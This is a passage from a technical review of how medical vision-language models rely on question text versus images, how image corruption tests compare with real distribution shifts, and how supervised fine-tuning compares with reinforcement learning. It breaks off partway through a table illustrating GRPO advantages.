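Kahl and colleagues report that the PEFT models improve on the no-image baseline by 33% on SLAKE, 18% on OVQA and 11% on MIMIC-CXR-VQA. These figures are not percentage points of closed-ended accuracy. Their detailed results imply accuracy gaps of about 27, 12 and 5 or 6 points, which rank the datasets in the same order.

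The images may contribute less than 27 points on SLAKE. The no-image model has access to all the information in the lookup table but scores ten points lower, so it evidently did not learn everything it could have from the questions. If both baselines cover the same test questions, the images add only 17 points to the best text-only result. The lookup score also shows that shortcuts remained even though Liu and colleagues balanced the answers when they built SLAKE.

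Answers to open-ended questions receive at least one star. Counting only the stars above that minimum, the no-image models earn 67% as many as the models with images on SLAKE, 71% as many on OVQA and 79% as many on MIMIC-CXR-VQA.

### Why repetition explains only part of the pattern

Kahl and colleagues attribute the strong baselines on OVQA to repeated questions. Each distinct question appears about 14 times in OVQA's training set, compared with 8 times in SLAKE's and twice in MIMIC-CXR-VQA's. Repetition gives a model more chances to learn a question's usual answer, which fits the finding that images help less on OVQA than on SLAKE.

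Images add the least on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, even though it has the least repetition and so should depend on them most. Repetition affects what a model can learn from text, but the gain from images also depends on how well the model reads them. Kahl and colleagues suggest that the image encoder may not be specialized enough to pick out fine detail in chest X-rays.

The encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gain from images varies widely around the average from method to method. Images add 14 to 20 points on the three patient splits with LoRA but nothing with prompt tuning, which scores 0.51 with images and 0.60 without them on the age split. The PEFT methods probably all received image vectors from the same frozen encoder, so prompt tuning must have failed to use information that LoRA could use.

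The share of distinct questions, 0.46, also overstates their variety, because the questions come from 48 templates. Two paraphrases count as distinct questions, but a language model can match them by meaning and learn one usual answer for both.

Comparing individual answers gives a similar result. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, the no-image model outscores the model with images on up to 25% of questions. Two models guessing independently between two options would produce the same figure, since the first would be right and the second wrong on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of questions.

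### What the images add after a shift

The no-image baseline can also help explain the drops under each shift. The table compares LoRA on LLaVA-Med with and without images, again on closed-ended questions. The last column is the difference between these two scores, before and after the shift.

| Withheld group | With images | Without images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE: X-rays | 0.88 → 0.45 | 0.64 → 0.47 | +0.24 → −0.02 |
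| SLAKE: organ size | 0.87 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.53 | +0.18 → −0.14 |
| OVQA: leg | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.70 | +0.12 → +0.07 |
| OVQA: organ system | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.43 | +0.11 → +0.31 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: women | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.51 | +0.20 → +0.25 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: other ethnicities | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.42 | +0.16 → +0.37 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: under 40 | 0.73 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.35 | +0.14 → +0.43 |

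On X-rays, the LoRA model does no better than a model that never receives the images. The image-free model also drops 17 points, so the other 26 points of the LoRA model's 43-point drop come from losing the benefit of the images. This split is only arithmetic, because the two models were trained separately and may use the questions differently.

The X-ray vectors contain useful information, because (IA)³ scores 0.64 with the same images and 0.47 without them. The encoder was probably frozen. If so, LoRA failed because of how the language model used the vectors after training only on CT and MRI.

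With LLaVA 1.6 as the base model, the results for the two methods reverse. On X-ray questions, LoRA scores 0.68 with images and 0.46 without, while (IA)³ scores 0.57 with images and 0.65 without. The loss is therefore not specific to LoRA.

The organ-system questions in OVQA show the opposite pattern. The usual answers learned from other questions help little here, and the no-image score falls by 30 points. The images make up for most of this drop, so the total score stays fairly stable even though the source of the correct answers shifts from the question text to the images.

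### Young patients and changed answer frequencies

Results with and without images differ most when models are fine-tuned on patients over 60 and tested on patients under 40. Without images, LoRA falls from 0.59 to 0.35, while the fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, with images, rises from 0.71 to 0.79. The contrast also holds within a single method, (IA)³, which falls from 0.60 to 0.34 without images and rises from 0.58 to 0.74 with them.

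A plausible interpretation, which Kahl and colleagues did not test, is that the common answers change with age. A model that always gives the usual answer from its training group has an accuracy in group g of

Σ_q P_g(q) · P_g(â(q) | q).

Suppose, hypothetically, that "yes" is correct for 60% of questions about older patients and 35% of those about younger patients, because younger chests show fewer abnormalities. A model that has learned to always answer "yes" would drop from 60% accuracy on older patients to 35% on younger ones, with no change in its behaviour. In Castro and colleagues' scheme, this would be a prevalence shift within what looks like a population shift.

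The score of 0.35 supports this interpretation, because a model that had started guessing would score closer to 0.5. The lower score suggests that the model's learned answers are now wrong more often than right. A model that can recognise a clear chest would not have this problem. But the mix of questions could also differ between the age groups, and the shifted set covers few radiographs. Counting the correct answers in each group would show whether the interpretation holds.

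The fully fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6, which was given images, falls from 0.53 to 0.33 on this split. The same base model, fine-tuned with (IA)³ and no images, falls similarly, from 0.59 to 0.34. This suggests that full fine-tuning left the model dependent on the questions. Testing only the change in gender would not have exposed this dependence, because the model appears robust to that change (0.59 to 0.61).

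### Medical training and four diagnoses

These failures may also have causes other than fine-tuning on a small question set. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) looked for them in four models as released, without fine-tuning any on the test tasks. They compared LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med 1.5, and Gemma 3 with MedGemma. The second model in each pair has had general medical training.

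The tasks were to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of skin lesions, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a common breast cancer) in microscope images. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The researchers asked about every image in six ways, with and without an instruction to answer in one word, and collected 19,200 responses. GPT-5.1 sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and refused.

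The table shows the percentage correct, followed by F1, for one-word answers, with both scores averaged over the six wordings. F1 here measures disease detection, not word overlap. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of diseased images the model identifies, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of diseased images it misses.

| Task | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA 1.6 | LLaVA-Med 1.5 |
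|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 60 / 70 | 79 / 83 | 69 / 66 | 58 / 25 |
| Pneumonia | 45 / 54 | 70 / 59 | 56 / 35 | 50 / 44 |
| Skin cancer | 32 / 42 | 58 / 60 | 50 / 36 | 49 / 38 |
| Breast cancer | 41 / 51 | 51 / 38 | 51 / 13 | 51 / 23 |

F1 can be misleading on these tasks. A model that reports disease in every image and one that never does would both get 50% right, but the first would have an F1 of 67 and the second an F1 of 0. On pneumonia, LLaVA-Med was right 50% of the time with all six wordings of the question, and its F1 was 0 for the two multiple-choice versions and 67 for the other four. For each wording, it must have given the same verdict on all 100 radiographs, so its answers depended on the wording and not on the images.

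McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training brings no consistent benefit, but the benefit seems to depend on the model pair. MedGemma answers a higher percentage of questions correctly than Gemma on the first three tasks, even if we exclude Gemma's refusals, while LLaVA-Med never beats LLaVA. This may be because MedGemma's medical training included the image encoder, whereas LLaVA-Med's left it frozen. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only two pairs and they also differ in size, architecture and training data.

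MedGemma is still sensitive to wording. Reversing the order of the answer options "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" raised its accuracy on the same images from 56% to 75%. Removing the one-word instruction lowered its average accuracy over all tasks from 68% to 36%, mainly because refusals rose from 1% to 38%. LLaVA's refusals rose from 0% to 72%. Changes this large could easily hide or imitate the effect of a distribution shift if the questions in two test sets were worded differently.

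A model might also recognise something in an image but fail to report it when asked a direct question. To test this, the researchers asked each model to describe the image in detail, then had GPT-5.1 diagnose from the description alone. Gemma's F1 on skin cancer rose by 23 points, to 65. MedGemma's F1 on pneumonia rose from 59 to 64, but its accuracy stayed at 70%. On the breast cancer images, the results remained near chance, so either the models did not detect the relevant features or their descriptions left them out.

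### Whether the encoder or a later step loses the information

To look at the image encoders directly, McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well their vectors separate images with and without each disease. They used the silhouette score, which for one image is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to images of the same class and b is the average distance to images of the other class. A score near 1 means well-separated classes, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The average was 0.10 for brain tumours and only 0.026 for pneumonia. LLaVA-Med's vectors were not consistently better separated than LLaVA's, which fits its frozen encoder.

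A score near zero does not prove that the information is missing. MedGemma's 70% accuracy on pneumonia shows that some usable information can survive. Most of the distance between two radiographs' vectors may come from the patient's size, the patient's position or the machine, while a small but reliable difference may indicate pneumonia. A simple classifier trained on the vectors would be a better test, because it could find that difference and ignore the rest.

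The ICML study *Beyond Accuracy* also covers the steps after the encoder. It divides failures on the medical VQA datasets SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD into three sources. In encoder instability, a change to the input alters the encoder's output. In cross-modal error propagation, an error in the image or the text affects how the model processes the other. In fusion-induced amplification, the step that combines image and text makes an existing error larger. LLaVA models combine them in the language model's attention blocks.

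Changing only the encoder altered calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) by up to 12%. Accuracy fell most when disturbances affected image and text together. How far each disturbance moved the combined representation had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the loss of performance.

The correlation is consistent with a fault in the fusion step but doesn't prove one. A severe disturbance would move the combined representation and lower accuracy even if the fusion step passed errors on without enlarging them. The study also disturbed its inputs artificially, so its results may not apply when the patients or imaging type change. Its finding that the encoder is only one of several weak points agrees with the X-ray results, where LoRA and (IA)³ performed very differently even though they probably used the same vectors.

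### Newer models without their images

Two studies of newer models removed or replaced the images in medical exam questions. Neither included a model fine-tuned for medicine, so they show whether general-purpose models also rely on text, but not how clinical fine-tuning affects them.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that they judged to require the image. They tested each model ten times with the real images and ten times with a blank placeholder.

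| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues regard GPT-4o's drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on images, but report that it came largely from refusals. A refusal shows that the model detected the missing image but doesn't show how well it would have read a real one. The other three models often described findings on the blank image, including invented features of heart tracings.

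The small drops don't show that these models ignore images either. Gemini gets 81.3% from the text alone, so a real image could add at most 18.7 points. It added 2.4, or 13% of the possible gain, compared with 41% for GPT-5-mini. The confidence intervals are wide, about ten points either side for the blank images. The high text-only scores also suggest that most of these questions did not need the image, or that the models had seen them in training, a possibility the researchers did not check.

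To address the first problem, Pokrywka and colleagues took 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams and classed 140 as image-dominant, meaning that the text contains almost no clinical information. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with the text alone and with the image added.

| Model | Image-dominant questions | Other questions |
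|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 54% → 74% | 81% → 84% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 43% → 72% | 82% → 84% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45% → 52% | 77% → 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% → 47% | 68% → 74% |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 29% → 29% | 45% → 48% |

GPT-5.6 clearly uses the images, scoring 19 or 29 points higher with them where they matter. LLaVA-Bielik, a much smaller Polish-language model, gains nothing from them. Without the image, GPT-5.6 still scores more than twice the guessing rate, perhaps partly because of the answer options. On a separate set of text-only questions, it chose the right answer 42.9% of the time when given only the options.

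Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that the models underuse visual evidence, partly because removing the question hurts them more than removing the image. That comparison is biased against the image, because the question specifies what the model has to find out. They also point to the lower scores on image-dominant questions, but those questions may be harder. Human candidates did about as well on questions with images as on text-only ones, but their results are not broken down by how much the image matters, so they don't show whether image-dominant questions are harder.

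*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a newer model with medical fine-tuning. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version further trained on medical image questions, using 400 questions from SLAKE and three other datasets. Without an image, the original model's score fell from 56.5% to 34.5%, while the medical version's fell only from 58.8% to 54.8%. Medical training seems to have made the images nearly irrelevant.

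With a plain grey image instead of no image, however, the original model scored 43.5% and the medical version 46.3%, almost equal drops of 13.0 and 12.5 points. The original model may have lost some accuracy without an image because the unusual input disrupted its answers, much as a blank image led GPT-4o to refuse. Kahl and colleagues avoid this problem by fine-tuning their no-image models without images, so the missing image is not new at test time.

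## Why corrupted images are a poor stand-in for real shifts

An image corruption is an artificial change to a test image, such as added blur, noise or brightness. Researchers often use corruptions to measure robustness because they can apply them to images they already have, without finding new patients or scanners. Such a test can replace real shifted data only if performance on corrupted images predicts performance on the real data, and the evidence for that is weak in medical VQA.

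### How researchers build a corruption test

A corruption test takes ordinary test cases, damages the images and keeps the questions and answers. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, write the operation as

I_c = Cᵢˢ(I₀; θ),

where I₀ is the original image, i is the type of corruption, s is its severity and θ contains its settings. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness corruption replaces each value x with min(1, αx). Noise adds a random number to each pixel. Blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small window around it.

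Medical versions of corruption tests add faults specific to each type of scanner. Cui and colleagues simulated metal streaks in CT, uneven brightness and ghost images in MRI, and scatter and grid patterns in X-rays. General corruptions can also represent technical causes of shift. In abdominal CT, *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) uses added noise to represent detector noise, blur to represent differences in scanner sharpness, and shrinking and re-enlarging an image to represent a mismatch in resolution. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) applies six image artefacts and five kinds of text error to medical VQA data from SLAKE and a second dataset.

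Someone also has to decide how strong each corruption should be. The simplest way is to fix the settings by hand. Cui and colleagues instead adjusted each corruption until the damaged image reached a target structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. For two matching patches u and v,

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂)],

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σᵤᵥ is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1. The mildest of the five levels had an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe 0.50 to 0.59. This makes different corruptions comparable in overall appearance, but SSIM takes no account of which details matter for a diagnosis. Blur could erase a hairline fracture and barely change the score.

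Three radiologists set the corruption levels for MedQ-Deg. They viewed each corruption over a continuous range of strengths and marked the highest strength that left diagnostic features intact and the strength at which diagnosis became difficult but remained possible.

### The direct comparison in SURE-VQA

Kahl and colleagues compared corruptions with real shifts using LLaVA-Med fine-tuned on SLAKE with (IA)³. They tested the model from each of the two SLAKE splits (one fine-tuned without X-rays, the other without questions about organ size) on in-distribution cases, corrupted copies of those cases, and the withheld group. They corrupted images with blur, noise and brightness changes at three strengths. Each corruption had a 50% chance of being applied to an image, and every image received at least one.

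| Model and test set | Closed-ended accuracy | RR | Open-ended score | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned without X-rays** | | | | |
| Original CT and MRI | 0.85 | | 4.36 | |
| Mild corruption | 0.83 | 0.98 | 4.25 | 0.98 |
| Medium corruption | 0.79 | 0.94 | 4.06 | 0.93 |
| Strong corruption | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3.84 | 0.88 |
| Real X-rays | 0.64 | 0.75 | 3.46 | 0.79 |
| **Fine-tuned without size questions** | | | | |
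| Original images, other questions | 0.87 | | 4.27 | |
| Mild corruption | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4.20 | 0.98 |
| Medium corruption | 0.82 | 0.94 | 4.02 | 0.94 |
| Strong corruption | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3.94 | 0.92 |
| Real size questions | 0.53 | 0.61 | 4.15 | 0.97 |

On closed-ended questions, relative robustness (RR) stays between 0.87 and 0.98 under corruption but falls to 0.75 on X-rays and 0.61 on size questions. A developer who ran only the corruption test would expect a loss of at most 11 points, but the actual losses were 21 points on X-rays and 34 on size questions. RR is more trustworthy here than when it ranks fine-tuning methods, because each comparison uses one model with one starting score.

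The exception is the open-ended size questions, where the model kept 97% of its score under the real shift. That is about the same as under mild corruption and better than under medium or strong corruption, so real shifts are not always harder than corrupted images.

For the strong corruption, Kahl and colleagues multiplied brightness by 4.5 to 6, if their "alpha" setting has its usual meaning. At a factor of 6, every pixel above one sixth of full brightness turns pure white. The model still kept 87% of its accuracy, which suggests that many SLAKE questions need little visual detail. For example, a washed-out scan may still be recognizable as a scan of the abdomen.

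The noise setting is harder to interpret. Kahl and colleagues list the noise's mean as the value they varied, from 0–0.06 at the mild level to 0.18–0.25 at the strong one, but they don't list its standard deviation. Raising the mean brightens the whole image, while the standard deviation controls the graininess that people usually call noise. If the mean is what they varied, the stronger "noise" was largely a second brightness change, and the three corruptions were less varied than their names suggest.

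### Limits of the comparison

The experiment used one base model, one fine-tuning method and one dataset, and the contrast could have been different with another method. Full fine-tuning of the same base model has an RR of 0.84 on X-rays, close to (IA)³'s 0.87 under strong corruption, though only because its score was very low to begin with. LoRA's RR on X-rays is 0.51, so its contrast could be much larger, but Kahl and colleagues did not test LoRA on corrupted images.

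RR also depends on the chosen severities. Stronger corruption would eventually have lowered it to 0.75, and weaker corruption could have kept it near 1. The three levels are not matched to the damage that images suffer in a clinic, so the experiment cannot establish that real shifts are generally worse than corruption. Even a corruption that produced an RR of 0.75 would not necessarily resemble a change to X-rays, since two different faults can make a model lose the same number of correct answers.

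The size questions change what is being asked, so corrupting the image could not imitate this shift at any strength. The closed-ended result depends on only about 17 questions. If we treat it as 9 right answers out of 17 and the in-distribution score as exact, the 95% interval for RR is 0.36 to 0.85. Its upper end is just below the 0.87 for strong corruption, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

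The X-ray result comes from a much larger test set, but its RR has a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds, not much smaller than the 0.12 gap from strong corruption. The X-ray questions may also be harder for LLaVA-Med for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, since it did much worse on them before any fine-tuning.

### What a corrupted image leaves unchanged

Corrupting the images in a test degrades their pixels but changes nothing else. The patients have the same anatomy and diseases, and the questions have the same answers in the same proportions. In Castro and colleagues' scheme, corruption is at most an acquisition shift and cannot represent a population or prevalence shift.

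In the earlier notation, with V for the image, Q for the question and A for the answer, a corrupted image c(V) satisfies

I(A; c(V) | Q) ≤ I(A; V | Q).

A corruption that does not depend on the answer can only remove information from the image or leave it unchanged. It cannot change H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. A model that has learned each question's usual answer can therefore keep giving it, however bad the images get. A real shift can change the usual answers. It can also bring in images that are informative, but in a form the model did not learn to use during fine-tuning.

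The no-image baseline shows this, because corrupting the images does not change the score of a model that never receives them. The table compares (IA)³ models fine-tuned with and without images in the X-ray split.

| Questions and test set | With images | Without images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended, original CT and MRI | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Closed-ended, strong corruption | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
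| Closed-ended, real X-rays | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Open-ended, original CT and MRI | 4.36 | 3.27 | 1.09 |
| Open-ended, strong corruption | 3.84 | 3.27 | 0.57 |
| Open-ended, real X-rays | 3.46 | 1.94 | 1.52 |

On closed-ended questions, strong corruption reduces the gain from images by 11 points, and real X-rays reduce it by a similar 13. The X-ray score is lower mainly because the text-only score also falls, by 8 points, which cannot happen under corruption because only the images change.

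The open-ended results differ even more. Strong corruption removes almost half of the gain from images. On X-rays, that gain rises from 1.09 to 1.52 stars, and the overall score falls because the answers learned from the questions stop working. So the two tests expose different weaknesses, and stronger corruption would not be more like the X-ray shift. This is only arithmetic on two separately trained models, and Kahl and colleagues did not do it, but the pattern is hard to explain if corruption is just a milder version of the X-ray shift.

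The same baseline shows why RR under corruption can look reassuring. Always giving each question's most frequent training answer scores 0.69 on the original CT and MRI questions, and would score the same on the corrupted copies. A model that scored 0.85 on the original images but got nothing from the corrupted ones could therefore still have an RR of 0.69/0.85 = 0.81. Under strong corruption, the (IA)³ model's lead over this baseline shrinks from 16 points to 5, a much larger loss than its RR of 0.87 implies. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues tested models on everyday photographs and replaced every photograph with a plain white image, the models kept more than half of their accuracy on all three question-based datasets.

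Some failures involve no change to the pixels. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Each patient had either a glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) or a metastasis (one that has spread there), and the models could also answer "unsure". On one type of scan, reversing the order of the slices changed MedGemma's answer for 48.9% of patients, and swapping the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt changed it for 67.8%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.4% and 11.1%. These changes include switches to and from "unsure", and some corrected an error. The researchers did not fine-tune the models for the task, so the results are not evidence about fine-tuning methods. But another hospital could easily store its slices in the opposite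 order, and a test that only adds blur and noise would not detect the models' sensitivity to that change.

Even a pure acquisition shift may not look like a random corruption. *SCORPION* (2025) isolates the effect of the scanner by using the same tissue samples on several microscope scanners, whose optics and sensors produce different colours, textures and contrast. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examines how such differences affect the vectors from image encoders. The vectors from each scanner form a cloud of much the same shape, and changing the scanner mostly moves the whole cloud:

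f(image from scanner B) ≈ f(image from scanner A) + δ,

with roughly the same δ for all the tissue. Corruptions drawn at random for each image, as in the SURE-VQA experiment, move the vectors by varying amounts and in varying directions. This evidence comes from pathology, and CT or MRI scanners may behave differently.

### The evidence from everyday photographs

The SURE-VQA experiment compares the size of two drops in performance. To find out whether corruption tests predict real robustness, researchers must check across many models whether those that do well on corrupted images also do well under real shifts. In the largest early study of this kind, Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

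Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. Among models designed for robustness or trained on extra data, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The square of 0.24 is about 0.06, so robustness to corruption accounted for about 6% of the variation in robustness to the new photographs. For adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that cause errors, the correlation was −0.05.

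These figures average over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found that some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to real shifts better than the average did, though none did so consistently. But training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that gains on artificial blur carried over to them. They also built a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of familiar objects. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of these. Training with two kinds of artificially altered images reduced the error to 53.2%, while pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data reduced it only to 62.8%.

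But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on shop fronts, those trained on street images from North America made roughly twice as many errors on images from France, and no method of altering the training images helped much. They conclude that some methods help consistently when texture and local image detail change, but not with changes such as geography. For a medical model, a different mix of patients and diseases seems more like a change in geography than like blur, although none of these papers tested medical images.

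A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), found a more favourable result in tests of models that outline roads, cars and other objects in street scenes. The models' performance under 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their performance on real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

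This contradicts the 0.24 less directly than it appears to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, and a better model usually does better on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect by using effective robustness. The two studies also used different real shifts. Bad weather damages an image much as a corruption does, while ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of ordinary quality.

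A corruption's name, or even its appearance, doesn't guarantee that it represents the real condition. Performance on artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867. But the correlation was only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Similarly, a simulated "motion artefact" in MRI can't be assumed to represent real motion until someone has compared it with scans of patients who moved.

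### Whether corruption tests rank fine-tuning methods correctly

A developer choosing a fine-tuning method needs an accurate ranking of the methods more than an accurate estimate of how far performance drops. Three studies have ranked methods, two of them using corrupted images.

| Study | Task | Change at test time | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and captions for everyday photographs | 96 image and 87 text corruptions | No overall winner |
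| Cui and colleagues | Outlining structures in medical images | General and medical image corruptions | Full fine-tuning most robust, LoRA least |
| Kahl and colleagues | Medical VQA | Seven real within-dataset shifts | No overall winner |

In 2023, Chen and colleagues compared 11 adaptation methods, counting versions that share parameters between tasks as separate methods. They used 96 image corruptions, made up of 19 types at five severities each and a blank image. On the VQAv2 dataset, the methods with usable accuracy all had an average RR between 84.8% and 85.8% under image corruption. RR varied far more across corruptions than across these methods, with a standard deviation of about 5 points across corruptions.

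The methods differed more on GQA, but the differences didn't favour one kind of method. LoRA had the highest RR there (91.2%) when each task had its own LoRA parameters, and almost the lowest (82.6%) when all tasks shared one set. Text corruptions did more damage than image corruptions on all three question-based datasets, so a test that corrupts only images would miss the more harmful kind. Errors in individual characters did the most damage.

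Chen and colleagues also included one real shift, which comes closest to a direct check on the ranking. They tested their models, which had no medical training, on VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. Full fine-tuning did poorly compared with the other methods with one language model but was second best with another. In the corruption tests on VQAv2, full fine-tuning of the first model was within a point of the best method, so those results did not predict its poor performance on VQA-RAD. All the VQA-RAD scores were fairly low, though, so the check is a weak one.

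Only Cui and colleagues conclude that one method, LoRA, is clearly worse. LoRA lost an average of 0.048 in overlap, against 0.025 for full fine-tuning, but this gap comes mostly from the segmentation model SAM-Med2D and is small in MedSAM. Under general corruptions, about half of the difference in SAM-Med2D comes from one dataset of skin images, on which LoRA lost 0.106 and full fine-tuning 0.029. The evidence that LoRA is fragile under corruption is therefore strong for SAM-Med2D on some kinds of image and weak for MedSAM.

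Cui and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods only on segmentation, so their results don't settle the question for VQA. A segmentation model has to place a boundary pixel by pixel, so blur affects it directly, and it can't learn the usual answers to questions as a VQA model can. For VQA, they tested five models on 500 samples without fine-tuning them, so those results don't show how fine-tuning methods compare. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points for MedGemma and 36.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started highest at 67.0%.

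A third task in the same study, visual grounding, does involve fine-tuned VLMs. The model has to draw a box around the part of an image that matches a description. After LoRA fine-tuning, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3% under corruption, and MedGemma 1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning makes models more skilled but less robust. But LoRA was the only fine-tuning method they used for grounding, so full fine-tuning might have done just as badly. They also applied LoRA to the image encoder, whereas Kahl and colleagues probably left the encoder frozen. Changing the encoder could plausibly make a model more sensitive to damaged pixels, in which case the result would not apply to LoRA in the language model.

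Chen and colleagues and Kahl and colleagues both found no overall winner, but this agreement doesn't prove that corruption tests work. Both studies could reach that result even if different methods did well on particular tests. A proper check would require fine-tuning the same medical VLM with several methods, ranking the methods on corrupted images and on real shifts, and comparing the rankings. Kahl and colleagues had the models for this but tested only (IA)³ on corrupted images.

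### What corruption tests are good for

A major advantage of corruption tests over real shifts is that they change only the image. The patient, question and reference answer stay the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from the damage to the image. With the X-ray split, we cannot separate the effects of imaging type, body region and questions. Testing on the same cases also reduces random variation. In the SURE-VQA experiment, the standard deviation of closed-ended RR between seeds was at most 0.03 under corruption, compared with 0.08 on X-rays.

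Researchers can also raise a corruption's severity step by step to find where a model begins to fail, or test a fault too rare to appear in an ordinary dataset. A hospital whose older MRI machine produces uneven brightness could simulate that fault to test a model before buying it. Artefacts specific to medical imaging matter in such tests because they made up nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions in Cui and colleagues' segmentation tests. A test borrowed from everyday photography could have missed them. For VQA without fine-tuning, however, ordinary blur did the most damage.

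MedQ-Deg is a good example of a more careful design. It has 24,894 question-answer pairs and covers 18 types of degradation and seven types of imaging. Radiologists removed cases in which the damage had destroyed the evidence needed for an answer, so that a wrong answer reflects a fault in the model. They also removed questions that were easy to answer from the text alone, which addresses the floor that such questions put under RR. A language model may still find cues in the text that a radiologist does not notice.

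The benchmark also measures whether a model becomes less certain as the image gets worse. Liu, Ning and colleagues asked each question several times and calculated confidence from the spread of the answers:

C = 1 − H/log K,

where H is the entropy of the answers and K is the number of options. If a model always gives the same answer, C is 1. If it chooses one of four options nine times out of ten and another option once, C is 0.77. They then subtracted accuracy from average confidence. Across 40 models, accuracy fell as images got worse while confidence stayed high, so the gap widened. C measures consistency and is not a probability of being right, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but its growth is informative. A clinician would want a model to become less certain when a scan is barely readable, and this is a property that undamaged images cannot test.

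Real images usually pass through several steps that can each alter them. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated uneven shading from the scanner, then changes in how software displays the image, then compression on export. A search program looked for the combination of settings that did the most harm while keeping the image similar to the original. These chains of steps greatly reduced the accuracy of several medical models related to CLIP on brain MRI, chest X-rays and abdominal CT. In the detailed results, a single step sometimes did as much harm as a chain or more, although the study describes chains as consistently more damaging.

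The models in that study classified images without fine-tuning and did not answer questions, so the results can't be used to rank the methods compared here. The study also searched for the worst processing settings for each image. Its results help find weak points by indicating how badly plausible processing could affect a model, but a clinic's ordinary settings would rarely be the worst ones.

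## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

All four methods that Kahl and colleagues compared are forms of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can use either approach with full fine-tuning or LoRA. In 2025, several groups reported that RL makes medical VLMs more robust than supervised fine-tuning does. Another group found that RL made its model less accurate on chest X-rays from a different hospital.

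### Imitating an answer and rewarding one

Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest towards the reference answer when the model would rarely have written it.

The usual RL method in medical VQA is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples several complete answers. Fixed rules give each answer a reward r, and the program then compares the rewards within the group:

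Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, gave one point for putting the reasoning and the final answer inside the required tags, and one point for choosing the correct option. Suppose that the correct option is C and that the model samples these four answers:

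| Sampled answer | Format | Accuracy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| C, with tags and different reasoning | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| A, with tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
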